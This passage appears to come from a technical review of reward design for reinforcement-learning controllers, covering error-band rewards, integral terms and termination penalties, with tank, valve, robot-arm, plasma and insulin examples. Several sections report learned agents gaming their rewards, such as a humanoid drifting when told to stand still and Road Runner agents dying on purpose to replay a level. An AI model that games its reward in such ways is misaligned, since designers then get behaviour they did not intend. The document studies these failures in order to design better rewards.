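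Another approach, used in the valve and tank controllers, puts the accumulated error into the observation instead of the reward. Schindler, Broghammer and colleagues (2024) studied this for electric motors in *Steady-State Error Reduction of Reinforcement Learning based Indirect Current Control*. The accumulated error gives the policy a signal it can use to supply a steady command when the error is zero, but it doesn't change how much reward the policy gains by removing the last bit of error.

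Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, build the accumulation into the controller's output by giving the actor a second output for each command. The software sums this second output, rather than the error, over time and adds the total to the first output. When the second output is zero, the total stays the same, so the controller can hold a steady command without the actor having to reproduce it exactly at every step. During training, a temporary extra penalty discourages the use of either output.

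Weber and colleagues tested the design on a simulated power inverter and a simulated electric motor. For each, they trained 550 agents with the design and 550 without it. They report that it reduces the steady-state error by up to 52%, but their results give slightly different figures. On the inverter, the steady-state penalty fell by 48%, from 0.0528 to 0.0273, which is 52% of its original value. On the motor, it fell by 62%, from 0.1236 to 0.0473. These penalties are averages of the square root of the error, so the error itself probably fell by more, perhaps by around 70% on the inverter and 85% on the motor.

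But these figures compare only the best agent of each kind. On the motor, the median ordinary agent did slightly better than the median modified one, and the modified agents varied more. Weber and colleagues chose the training settings with the accumulation in place and used them for both kinds, which probably favoured the modified agents. An ordinary PI controller matched the best modified agent on the inverter and easily beat it on the motor, with a penalty of 0.0002.

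A more recent comparison also favours an integral term. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained agents that adjust the settings of conventional controllers, and tested them under simulated cyberattacks such as false sensor readings. They kept the penalties on movement fixed and varied only the error term. The best resilience, with low tracking error, came from rewarding each step's decrease in

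$$V = e^2 + \lambda_I I^2$$

where I is the accumulated error and λ_I sets its weight. They call this a Lyapunov reward, after the functions that control theorists use to prove stability by showing that a quantity keeps falling.

Rewarding a decrease in V is closely related to penalising its level. Over a long run, the discounted sum of the decreases in V equals its starting value minus (1−γ) times the discounted sum of its later values. Apart from the movement penalties, then, maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising a quadratic penalty on the error and the accumulated error. The two forms differ in how heavily they weight the error relative to the movement penalties, and when decreases are rewarded, this weight shrinks as γ approaches 1. Because I keeps its sign here, the controller can bring it back to zero only by balancing earlier errors on one side with errors on the other,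 so this term encourages some overshoot.

### Rounded exponentials in recent robots

Many controllers from 2025 and 2026 use the Gaussian curve exp(−e²/σ²). *UniLab* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, uses it for every term that rewards copying a reference movement. Near zero error, the Gaussian is almost exactly 1 − e²/σ², a quadratic reward. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same kind of local equivalence for an exponential of a Lyapunov function.

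When a reward curve is flat at its peak, even the best policy can have an offset if another part of the reward favors moving away from the setpoint. Suppose that part adds p to the reward for each unit of error in one direction. With a penalty of qe², the best error is then p/(2q), which is never zero, whereas a penalty of a|e| keeps the best error at exactly zero as long as p is less than a.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, gave a simulated humanoid a rounded exponential reward for matching its commanded speed, with σ = 0.5 metres per second. When told to stand still, the robot crept forward every time. Bora suggests that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing, so drifting slightly increases other parts of the reward. Drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earns 85% of the speed reward. Bora added an absolute-value penalty on speed that applies only when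 the command is to stand, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The result comes from one robot whose training continued through several stages, not from repeated runs, but it fits the formula well.

Narrowing the curve helps, but the top stays flat. *HOFLON* (2025), a controller for changing grades on a paper machine, combines a squared-error penalty with a rounded exponential bonus of width 0.1. Near the setpoint, the bonus makes the penalty for a small error about 100 times larger than the squared term alone would, but a strong enough competing reward term could still shift the best error away from zero. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* uses a pointed curve, exp(−k|e|), which can prevent this shift because the reward starts falling as soon as the error leaves zero, at about 0.185 per metre for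 the position term.

Rounded exponentials give almost no direction far from the setpoint, so designers often add a second term. *HuMBLE* (2026) combines the exponential with a quadratic penalty on large errors. *Knowledge-Distilled End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Smooth 6-DOF Thrust Control and Rapid Adaptation* (2026) rewards an underwater vehicle for moving towards the target.

Researchers sometimes choose an error curve for reasons other than offset. *Real Time Control of Tandem-Wing Experimental Platform Using Concerto Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses absolute errors because they make a convergence proof easier. *Reinforcement Twinning for Hybrid Control of Flapping-Wing Drones* (2025) still uses squared errors.

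### How sharp a curve the learner can use

Vona and Lauga (2021), in *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning*, varied sharpness directly. Their controller adjusts the speed of four rotating cylinders in a simulated fluid to keep a droplet at the centre, where the flow would otherwise carry it away. The reward at each step is

$$R = \exp\left(-p\,(1-\cos\theta)\right)$$

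where θ is the angle between the droplet's movement and the direction of the centre, and p sets how sharply the reward peaks. The curve therefore depends on the direction of movement and not on the size of the error.

Controllers learned badly at both p = 0.01 and p = 10, while values from 0.5 to 1.5 gave nearly the same results as one another. With p = 0.01, moving straight towards the centre earns 1 and moving straight away earns 0.98, so the reward barely separates good actions from bad ones. With p = 10, a movement 60 degrees off course already earns less than 0.01 and anything worse earns practically nothing, so the reward doesn't usefully separate poor actions from terrible ones. Scale may explain part of the problem at p = 0.01, since the range of rewards is more than 40 times smaller than at p = 1 but the learning steps stayed the same size. Vona and Lauga found that step size affected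 learning speed more than any other setting they tried.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) also found a wide tolerance for a simulated walker learning from demonstrations. Changing the width of the reward curve from 0.1 to 5 made little difference. Learning was better and more stable with a logarithmic curve, which falls off more slowly at large distances, than with a rounded exponential.

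Weber and colleagues trained all their agents with square-root rewards, and the ordinary agents learned without the general instability that Engel and Babuška saw. A sharp point at zero error therefore doesn't make learning unstable for every algorithm and plant. It doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the ordinary agents kept a noticeable steady-state error.

Of the three faults, offset has the best-supported link to the curve. Switching from squared to absolute error reduced it by a factor of 3 on the arm and by factors of roughly 90 and 400 in the two driving tasks, probably because the squared curve has no slope at zero error. The evidence that a sharp curve causes oscillation is weaker, since both the arm and driving experiments sharpened the movement penalties at the same time. As for slow learning, the arm learned fastest at first with the quadratic reward, and Garcés and colleagues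 found that an absolute-error penalty converged faster than their integral reward but was less robust. With the droplet, learning suffered only when the curve was far too flat or far too sharp.

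## Rewards for staying inside an allowable-error band

A squared-error reward is flat at a single point, the setpoint. An allowable-error band makes the reward flat over a whole range of errors. The designer chooses a margin Δ, treats any error smaller than Δ as good enough, and gives all such errors the same reward. In the simplest version, all larger errors also share a single, lower reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{in}} & \text{if } |e| < \Delta \\ r_{\text{out}} & \text{if } |e| \ge \Delta \end{cases}$$

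For the water tank, Δ is 0.1. The reward is 10 inside the band and −1 outside it, not counting the −100 for reaching a limit.

| Size of error | Band reward | Reciprocal reward, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 0.099 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.1 |

A controller that holds a tank's level 0.099 below its setpoint forever earns as much reward as one that tracks the setpoint perfectly, and so does one that lets the level keep swinging inside the band. As with the reciprocal reward, a fluctuating error can earn more than a steady error outside the band. A steady error of 0.2 earns −1 per step, while an error alternating between 0 and 0.4 earns an average of 4.5.

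### Finding the band

Since all errors outside the band receive the same reward, the total reward depends on how long the level is outside the band, not how far. A response that is off by 9 for two steps scores higher than one that is off by 0.11 for three.

An error-band reward also makes early training difficult, because reducing the error from 9 to 1 doesn't change the reward. The learner has no indication of which way to go until it enters the band by chance. With the tank's random setpoints and starting levels, only about 2% of episodes begin inside the band. The level can also cross the band without earning the reward, because the reward depends only on the level at the end of each one-second step. In the validation run, the level rose from 1 to 10 in about three steps, or 3 units per step. At that speed, a step would end inside a band 0.2 wide in about one of every 15 crossings.

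Once the controller has entered the band by chance enough times, the critic can learn which direction leads there. Although the reward is constant outside the band, the return is higher from states closer to it, because a controller that arrives sooner receives the reward of 10 for longer. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the return is about 946 from five steps away, 800 from twenty steps away and −100 for never arriving. The constant reward outside the band makes the band hard to find, but the best policy still heads there.

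Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyIK*, faced the same difficulty with a seven-jointed robot arm. Their controller has to bring the gripper to within 1 millimetre and 0.2 degrees of a target position and orientation, and keep it there. The basic reward is 1 inside this tolerance and 0 outside. Because an arm that starts far away rarely earns this reward, they added graded terms that reward getting closer to the target. For training on a physical arm, where every attempt takes up robot time, they also started the arm close to the target and gradually increased the starting distance.

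### What a score of 978 leaves open

As worked out earlier, the trained agent's score of 978 means that the level was inside the band on 98 steps and outside it on 2. The score doesn't show where in the band the level settled, which could be anywhere strictly between 9.9 and 10.1 for a setpoint of 10.

MathWorks stops training at an average reward of 900, which is a looser standard because it corresponds to about 91 steps inside the band per run. The average could still reach 900 if four of the five test runs were as good as the validation run and the fifth spent 37 of its 100 steps outside the band.

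An older version of the example, MathWorks' *Create Simulink Environment and Train Agent*, stops training when the average episode reward over 20 episodes of up to 200 steps exceeds 800. If it used the same reward, full-length episodes could exceed that threshold with only 91 of 200 steps inside the band. Random exploration disturbs the level during training, so the finished controller may well do better than its training score suggests.

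Ari (2024), in *Steady state error in DDPG control*, a question on MathWorks' user forum, describes retraining the example's agent after halving the time step from 1 second to 0.5 and raising the stopping score from 2,000 to 4,000. The retrained agent had a steady-state error that the original didn't have.

There is too little evidence to blame the band for the offset, although an offset below 0.1 could persist because it loses no reward, whereas a larger one would lose 11 points on every step. The discount factor γ sets how many future steps count, so halving the time step halves the horizon in seconds unless the designer changes γ. A month later, Ari posted a solution that removed a limit on the accumulated error in the observation, added layers to both networks and used different random seeds. Ari kept the same reward but made the other changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

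Training can also go wrong on the default example. In *RL Water Tank example by MATLAB does not converge*, another forum user reports that the agent learned well at first, but then the critic's estimate exploded and the reward fell from nearly the maximum to below zero. Offsets are common in learned controllers. In *PC-Gym*'s simulation of four connected tanks, the best-scoring of three learning algorithms still left a significant offset in one tank's level.

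### Sitting at the edge

Because the reward is constant inside the band, any other reward term, however small, can determine which level within the band is best. Suppose the designer adds a small penalty for pump voltage. Holding the tank at 9.9 takes about 0.5% less voltage than holding it at 10, and every level between the two gets the same 10 points, so the best level is just inside the lower edge.

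By contrast, a weak competing term causes only a small offset or none under the squared and absolute-value penalties of the previous section.

Noise moves the best level back towards the centre. A level too close to the edge sometimes crosses it, and each crossing loses 11 points. If noise with standard deviation σ affects the error used for the reward, and the competing term adds p for each unit of offset, the average reward at an offset x is

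$$10 - 11\,P(\text{outside}) + p\,x$$

With p = 1, the extra reward for sitting at the edge is at most 0.1 per step, or 1% of the reward for being inside the band. The best offset falls from about 0.065 when σ is 0.01 to 0.034 when σ is 0.02 and 0.007 when σ is 0.03. Edge-sitting should therefore be worst in low-noise plants with good sensors and in noise-free simulators.

A penalty on movement can have a similar effect. A level rising from below enters the band at 9.9, and going on to 10 would require further pump adjustments without increasing the reward. The controller then gets the most reward by stopping the level soon after it enters the band, on whichever side it came from.

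The same reasoning applies to heating a building. If a controller receives a fixed reward for any temperature between 20 and 24 °C and is penalised for energy use, its best policy in winter is to stay just above 20 °C. An insulin controller that is rewarded for time in a target glucose range and penalised for each dose would tend to keep glucose near the top of the range. These are predictions from the formulas, not measurements of trained controllers.

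Whether this is misspecification depends on what the designer meant by the band. If 20 °C is as acceptable as 22 °C, the reward should encourage saving energy at 20 °C. The glucose case is more worrying because the two ends of the range may not carry the same risk.

### Bands on several errors at once

The robot arm succeeds only if its position and orientation are both within tolerance. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward based on the sum of the two errors lets a reduction in one offset the other. The learner can keep lowering whichever error is easier to reduce while the other stays outside its tolerance.

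Measured in units of their tolerances, errors of 0.2 and 1.6 add up to 1.8, and so do errors of 0.9 and 0.9. Only the second pair is acceptable. Liu and colleagues therefore use the larger of the two:

$$\rho = \max\left(\frac{\text{position error}}{1\text{ mm}},\ \frac{\text{rotation error}}{0.2^\circ}\right)$$

The arm is within tolerance exactly when ρ is 1 or less, and reducing ρ always means reducing the worse error. The argument is sound, but the experiments don't compare this formula with a sum, so we don't know how much it improves training.

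Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with controllers for DIII-D, a research machine in California that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. Their reward has three parts, for the shape of the plasma boundary, the position of the plasma's centre, and the position of a point called the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself. They combine the parts with a smooth function that depends mostly on the lowest of the three. (The product of two rewards in the bioreactor study by Espinel-Ríos and colleagues has a similar purpose.)

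A reward that concentrated on the worst error didn't eliminate it on the real machine. The later controllers usually kept the plasma's centre within 0.7 centimetres of its target, but the X-point was typically about 4 centimetres off vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulator and the machine, particularly in the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which they did not control during training. The reward was computed in the simulator, so it couldn't train the controllers to correct errors that occurred only on the machine.

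### Entering and staying

The tank controller receives a reward of 10 on every step inside the band, which encourages it to stay there. A single bonus for entering the band does not, because leaving afterward does not reduce that bonus. A bonus for *every* entry is worse, since the controller can collect it repeatedly by leaving and coming back.

Liu and colleagues reward entering and staying separately. The term for entering depends on the lowest ρ reached so far, and the arm earns something only when it beats that record:

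$$U(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(2(1-\rho)\right)\right]$$

The reward for a new record is the increase in U over its value at the previous record, multiplied by a weight of about 27. An arm that starts far from the target gets about 13 for reaching the edge of the tolerance and about 13 more for reaching zero error. It can get each amount only once per target, so it gains nothing from this term by moving back and forth. The term for staying, called the dwell reward, is 1 for every step inside the tolerance.

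They removed the dwell reward and retrained the controller in simulation, with three training runs for each version and 4,120 test tasks. The median time to reach the tolerance barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.69 seconds, but the arm left the tolerance more often. Among tasks where the arm entered the tolerance, the share where it failed to stay there for the whole final second rose from 2.4% to 7.8%. Overall success fell from 93.5% to 91.5%.

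The effect is modest, partly because the remaining terms still discouraged leaving the band. One of them penalizes the arm for any increase in ρ above its record. On its own, a reward for entering the band would probably have done worse.

How the controller produced its commands mattered more. An arm sags under its own weight, so its commanded joint angles must differ slightly from the real ones to hold a position. In PolicyIK, each action adds to the previous command, so an action of zero keeps this difference in place. When Liu and colleagues removed the difference from the policy's observations, the share of failures to stay rose to 10.3%. When they also computed every command afresh from the measured joint angles, so that an action of zero no longer held the command steady, it rose to 82%, even with the dwell reward still in place.

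Tests on a physical arm also show why reaching the tolerance and holding it are worth measuring separately. Within 25 seconds, the learned controller reached the tolerance on 54 of 60 tasks and held it throughout the final 5 seconds on 43. The best of four conventional controllers reached it on 48 but held it on only 17. In one example, a conventional controller kept correcting small errors and repeatedly moved out of the tolerance. This comparison changes the whole controller, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

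### Adding a slope around the band

Many designs keep the reward flat inside the band and let it fall gradually outside, so the learner gets more reward as it moves closer to the band. In the plasma controllers' reward, each part is 1 up to a set "good" distance and falls smoothly to 0.1 at a set "bad" distance.

Subbotin and colleagues set the bad distance to 8 centimetres and the good distance to zero, which removes the flat region altogether. With these settings, the formula reduces to

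$$R = 1 - \tanh(0.184\,d)$$

where d is the distance in centimetres. This is the pointed hyperbolic-tangent curve that some of the robot controllers described earlier also use. An error of 1 centimetre earns 0.82, and one of 2 centimetres earns 0.65. The choice makes sense in a simulator that can compute the reward from the exact plasma shape, while the policy receives noisy sensor readings.

*Modelling, Positioning, and Deep Reinforcement Learning Path Tracking Control* (Caponio, Stano and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward for steering a small robotic car along a path. The reward is proportional to −ln|e| at moderate distances from the path and constant below a lower threshold. The slope of −ln|e| grows without limit as the error approaches zero, so the threshold caps the reward, much as λ does in the reciprocal reward. Below the threshold, the controller has no incentive to reduce the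 error further.

They include the flat region because measurement errors make very precise tracking impossible in practice, and they don't want the agent to spend training time trying to achieve it. The reward for the car's heading has a flat region for the same reasons. A separate penalty on the rate of steering discourages rapid back-and-forth movements, which could damage the steering mechanism or shorten its life.

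This combination of a flat region and a movement penalty could in principle lead the car to settle at the edge of the band. On a long, steady bend, though, the steering angle is constant wherever the car sits in the band, so the steering-rate penalty is the same at every position. Another term, which compares the steering angle with that of a conventional controller, could favour a particular position. Caponio and colleagues report no tendency to settle at the edge.

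On a figure-of-eight path, their physical car had a maximum error about 8 times smaller than with one conventional controller, and it steered through smaller angles on average than with two others. They did not train a version without the flat region, so it is unclear how much the flat region contributed. They measured control effort by the average size of the steering angle, not how fast it changes, so the results don't show whether the steering would wear less.

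Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-learning-assisted control of four-roll mills*, add a band on top of a slope instead. They extend the droplet experiment of Vona and Lauga, in which four rotating cylinders guide a droplet to the centre of a fluid, to flows where inertia matters. The earlier reward, which depends only on the direction of movement, did not work well there. They added a second term that rises as the droplet approaches the centre, and a fixed bonus c within a target distance:

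$$R = e^{-p(1-\cos\beta)} + e^{-qh} + \begin{cases} c & \text{if } h \le h_e \\ 0 & \text{if } h > h_e \end{cases}$$

Here β is the angle between the droplet's movement and the direction to the centre, h is the droplet's distance from the centre, h_e is the target distance, and p and q set how sharply the first two terms fall.

They tested the terms by adding them one at a time. With the direction term alone, the droplet didn't get close enough. The distance term brought it closer, and the bonus made training converge more reliably on the target distance. Doubling the bonus from 2 to 4 made only a slight difference. Inside the band, the distance term still increases the reward from the edge to the centre, but only by about 0.07 out of a total of about 4.

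These results mainly concern getting the droplet within the target distance, since Dai and colleagues counted a training episode as successful if the droplet's closest approach was within that distance. Holding the droplet near the centre is a further task, because without control it drifts away exponentially.

### How wide to make it

A band should be wide enough that sensor noise rarely pushes the measured error outside it. If the true level is exactly at the setpoint and the noise has a standard deviation equal to Δ, the measured error is inside the band only 68% of the time, and the average reward is about 6.5 instead of 10. If Δ is instead three times the standard deviation, the average is 9.97 and the reward is almost constant. By contrast, the reciprocal reward with a small λ varied widely under noise even when the controller held the true level at the setpoint.

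A wider band is also easier to find. Tripling the tank's Δ to 0.3 would triple the share of episodes that start inside the band, to nearly 6%, but it would also allow an offset three times as large.

Friction in the valve is a reason to give the band a minimum width. The valve's smallest movement eventually changes the flow by about 18.6, so a flow just outside a narrow band may jump over it. If Δ is more than about 9.3, a single movement can always bring a steady flow inside the band, and the valve can then stay still without losing any reward. With a narrower band, the controller may need to overshoot and come back, which adds movement and wear. A Δ of 9.3 is a tolerance of about 9% at the test flow of 100, which may be too loose for the process the valve serves.

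When a process has a real tolerance, a band expresses it directly and makes the score easy to interpret. In the tank example, if the level never hit a limit, an average reward of R per step means that the level was inside the band for a fraction (R + 1)/11 of the time. A designer who also cares about position within the band can add a small absolute-error penalty, with a steeper slope than any competing term, and report the steady-state error separately from the score.

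## Large penalties for breaking a limit

Both running examples subtract 100 points from the controller's reward when the level or flow reaches a limit. In the tank, reaching a limit also ends the episode, so the controller receives no further rewards or penalties. To judge whether 100 is a large penalty, a designer therefore has to know the total reward the controller would have received in the remaining steps.

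### When ending the episode pays

Suppose a controller cannot avoid losing c points on every step while an episode continues. If the episode never ends, its return is −c/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the controller can end the episode immediately for a single penalty P, doing so gives a higher return whenever P is less than c/(1−γ).

In the tank, c is 1 outside the band and MathWorks sets γ to 0.99, so the threshold is exactly 100. The penalty is also 100, which may be a coincidence. The tank adds the penalty to the usual −1, so an immediate violation gives a discounted return of −101, while staying outside the band forever gives −100. If the limit is k steps away, heading for it gives −(100 + 0.99^(k−1)). Ending the episode is therefore worse than staying outside the band, but by at most one point.

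A critic's estimates can easily be wrong by more than one point, so a learner that hasn't yet found the band has almost no incentive to avoid the limits. The best policy is unaffected, because it reaches the band and earns hundreds of points.

The same penalty gives very different margins at other discount factors:

| γ | Cost of staying outside the band forever | Cost of an immediate violation |
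|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 101 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 101 |

The situation in the third row could easily arise by accident. If an engineer halves the tank's time step and raises γ to about 0.995 to keep the same horizon in seconds, the penalty of 100 becomes too small. A controller that can't reach the band then loses about half as much reward by overflowing the tank as by continuing to run.

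The table's figures are for an unlimited number of steps, but a tank episode lasts at most 100. Over 100 steps, the total discounted penalty for staying outside the band is only 63.4, which leaves a comfortable margin. The figure that applies depends on how the software records the time limit. If it stores the last step as a real ending, the critic learns that no reward follows, and the total is 63.4. If it stores that step as an interruption, the critic adds its estimate of later rewards, and the total stays near 100.

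### When every reward is negative

A tank controller gains by ending the episode only if it can't reach the band. But when every reward is negative, ending early can be the best policy even if the agent can reach its goal. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-state example with no discounting, in which the agent loses one point per step. The goal is two steps from the start, an unsafe state is one step from the start, and reaching either ends the episode. The agent loses 2 points by going to the goal and 1 by going to the unsafe state, so the best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state unless the agent loses more than 2 points by entering it.

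*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes the same problem in an insulin controller. Its reward is the negative of a risk score for the patient's blood glucose, so it is always below zero. The controller would get the highest return by driving glucose to a dangerous level as fast as possible, because that ends the simulation. The designers therefore subtracted 100,000 from the reward if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 milligrams per decilitre. With γ = 0.99, that penalty is large enough as long as the average reward per step for continuing is above −1,000. They also tried rewarding time in a target range, which gives the controller no reason to end the simulation early, but kept the risk score because it led to fewer episodes of low glucose.

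*An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the tank's penalties for another insulin controller. The controller loses 100 points, and the episode ends, when glucose leaves the range from 70 to 200. It loses 1 point on any step when glucose is below 100 and not clearly rising, or above 150 and clearly rising, so it loses 1 point per step at a steady reading of 90. If γ were above 0.99, a controller stuck at that reading would lose less by letting the patient's glucose fall below 70. In most cases it could instead raise glucose by giving less insulin, so the best policy need not let glucose fall that far.

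*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also on diabetes, makes the penalty proportional to the number of steps remaining. This scaling makes sense because the negative reward that a controller avoids by ending an episode early also grows with that number. But the penalty shrinks to almost nothing near the end of an episode, even though a dangerous glucose level is just as harmful then as at the start.

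### Where zero lies

In *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, Traue, Book and colleagues (2019) offer two ways to keep a controller from breaking motor limits just to end the episode. Their basic rewards lie between −1 and 0, so the worst possible return from continuing is −1/(1−γ), and they set the penalty for breaking a limit to that value. Alternatively, the user can add 1 to every reward, so that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They argue that no penalty is then necessary, because continuing can't earn less than the zero earned by ending the episode.

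These two options are the same objective. If the violation comes after T steps, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (r_t+1) = \left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t - \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\right] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the return with shifted rewards and no penalty. The bracket is the return with the original rewards and the penalty, and the last term is the same for every policy. Both designs therefore rank policies in the same order, although a learning algorithm may work better with one than the other.

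Adding b points to every step has the same effect as raising the termination penalty by b/(1−γ). This constant makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, but it matters a great deal when the controller can end them. Simulated walking tasks often include such a constant, called an alive bonus. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed the alive bonus from their test tasks because it builds the safety goal into the task reward.

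Traue and colleagues trained ten DDPG agents to control a motor's speed with the shifted reward. The agents broke limits as often at the end of 7.5 million training steps as at the beginning. Traue and colleagues suggest that good control keeps the current at its maximum allowed value, where a little exploration noise is enough to push it over the limit. But they reduced the noise during training, so violations should have become rarer if noise were the only cause. Perhaps the agents moved closer to the limit as the noise shrank.

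A penalty that makes ending the episode unattractive may still do little to discourage risk. Suppose the tank's setpoint is close to the top and disturbances are strong, so the tank overflows with probability q at each step inside the band. The controller can also wait safely outside the band at −1 per step. With a penalty of 100 and γ = 0.99, staying in the band has the higher return for any q up to 92%, because overflowing lowers the return hardly more than waiting does. With a penalty of 1,000, staying in the band has the higher return only for q up to about 1.2%.

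### What termination takes away

For a controller that can keep the error within the band, termination matters far more than the explicit penalty. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 per step adds up to a discounted return of 1,000, ten times the 100-point penalty. A violation ends the episode and loses that future reward, so termination alone would deter it. The explicit penalty matters mainly before the learner has found the band, when it has no such reward to lose.

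If a violation doesn't end the episode, ten steps in the band offset the penalty (eleven with discounting). Each step inside the band earns 11 more than a step outside, so the controller can raise its total reward by breaking a limit once if that gets it to the band ten steps sooner. This doesn't happen with the tank, because neither limit lies between the level and its setpoint. It could happen with a heater, if running the element above the safe temperature warmed the room faster.

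What happens after the violation matters too. In the video game Road Runner, the player loses a life when the pursuing Coyote catches the bird. According to *Trial without Error* (2017), learning agents have found that dying at a precise moment sends them back to repeat part of Level 1. They score more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master, so they die on purpose. The life is lost but the scoring continues. In general, a violation followed by a restart pays when

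$$\gamma V_{\text{restart}} - P > V_{\text{continue}}$$

where each V is the return expected from that point. The paper calls the trick a local optimum (better than similar policies, but not the best) in which a human player would never get stuck. The agent's own lack of skill on Level 2 keeps V for continuing low.

Training software can create the same incentive if it resets the plant after a violation without recording a termination. The critic then counts rewards from the next episode as a consequence of the violation. In the tank, the reset also draws a new setpoint and a new level, which might be closer together than the old ones.

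### A penalty later against a reward now

Discounting shrinks future penalties. At γ = 0.9, the valve study's setting, a penalty of 100 that is 44 steps ahead counts as about 1. At γ = 0.99, it counts as about 64. A low γ therefore suits a plant with a long delay or a slow response poorly, because many steps can pass between a bad command and the violation it causes.

The valve's final reward combined this penalty with the reciprocal of the error. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and an episode that ends on violation, three possible behaviours compare as follows:

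| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Zero error for two steps, then a violation | 109 |
| Error of 0.1 forever | 90.9 |
| Zero error forever | 1,000 |

The return of 109 is 100 for the first step, plus 90 for the second, minus 81 for the discounted penalty. This is higher than the return of a controller that stays safely within 0.1 of the setpoint forever.

A controller would choose the violation only if no safe option earned more reward. If the plant can hold a steady error below about 0.08 without breaking a limit, the controller earns more by doing so. Breaking the limit therefore earns more only on an unusual plant, such as one whose setpoint lies very close to a limit and whose output can match the setpoint only briefly as it passes. This follows from the reward formula, and the valve study provides no evidence that a trained controller behaves this way.

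The comparison depends heavily on λ, which Siraskar does not report. With λ = 0.1, the peak reward is 10, and the reckless policy returns −62 while the steady error returns 50. With λ = 0.001, the peak reward is 1,000, and even a single exact step followed by a violation returns 910, while the steady error returns 99.

The longer the controller can collect rewards before the violation, the larger the penalty has to be, because the extra steps earn more reward and delay the penalty. With λ = 0.01, a penalty of about 122 would make two exact steps followed by a violation no better than the steady error of 0.1. The penalty would have to be about 1,600 for ten exact steps and about 93,000 for 44.

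### How large a penalty is enough

Thomas and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general rule. They start from the fact that a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car travelling too fast towards a pedestrian may already be too close to stop. They call a state irrecoverable if a violation follows whatever the controller does from then on. They assume that the violation follows within H steps, and that the plant is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

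In their version, a violation costs C points on that step and on every step afterwards, which is the same as a single penalty of C/(1−γ). Let the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action can at best earn r_max for H steps before the penalty starts. A safe action can at worst earn r_min forever. Multiplying both returns by 1−γ to clear the fractions, the safe action comes out ahead if

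$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

If H is zero, the single penalty must exceed −r_min/(1−γ), the threshold derived earlier for ending an episode. The table shows the single penalty the rule requires for longer warnings, assuming the lowest reciprocal reward is zero.

| Steps before the violation (H) | Tank reward, γ = 0.99 | Tank reward, γ = 0.9 | Reciprocal, λ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 |
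|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 22 | 111 |
| 5 | 157 | 86 | 694 |
| 10 | 216 | 215 | 1,868 |
| 20 | 345 | 805 | 7,225 |

The tank's penalty of 100 fails this test even with one step of warning. But the test is deliberately pessimistic, since it compares the highest-reward unsafe path with the lowest-reward safe one. A tank controller that stays safe can normally reach the band and earn hundreds of points.

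Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, replace the pessimistic figure with the return that a safe controller can really achieve. Their sufficient penalty is any p above

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here T is the longest the plant can take to fail from an irrecoverable state. R_doomed is the highest reward available in such states, R_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads to or continues from one, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the plant recoverable. V_safe is the lowest return the best safe controller gets across all recoverable starting points.

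If the tank controller can always reach the band within about 20 steps, V_safe is around 800. With a short warning time, p* is then negative, so any penalty makes the best policy safe. If the pump were too weak to reach some setpoints, V_safe would fall to −100 and the penalty would again have to exceed 100.

Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any penalty above p*, every policy that maximises the penalised return avoids violations from every recoverable starting point. They also prove that such a policy is the best among those that avoid violations, so raising the penalty further does not reduce performance. In this idealised setting, a designer who is unsure of p* can choose a very large penalty.

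### Rewards that raise the threshold

Massiani and colleagues use the example of a robot on a shelf to show how p* depends on the plant. The robot loses reward at a rate of 1 while it is on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives off the edge, it gains reward at a rate of 1 until it hits the floor. With a discounting time constant of 1, the penalty for hitting the floor has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 39 if it takes 3 units, and 295 if it takes 5.

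A longer horizon helps up to a point. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from about 59 at a time constant of 0.2 to about 4.2 at a time constant of 1.5. As the time constant increases further, the threshold rises towards 6, because a longer horizon gives more weight to the reward lost in crossing the shelf.

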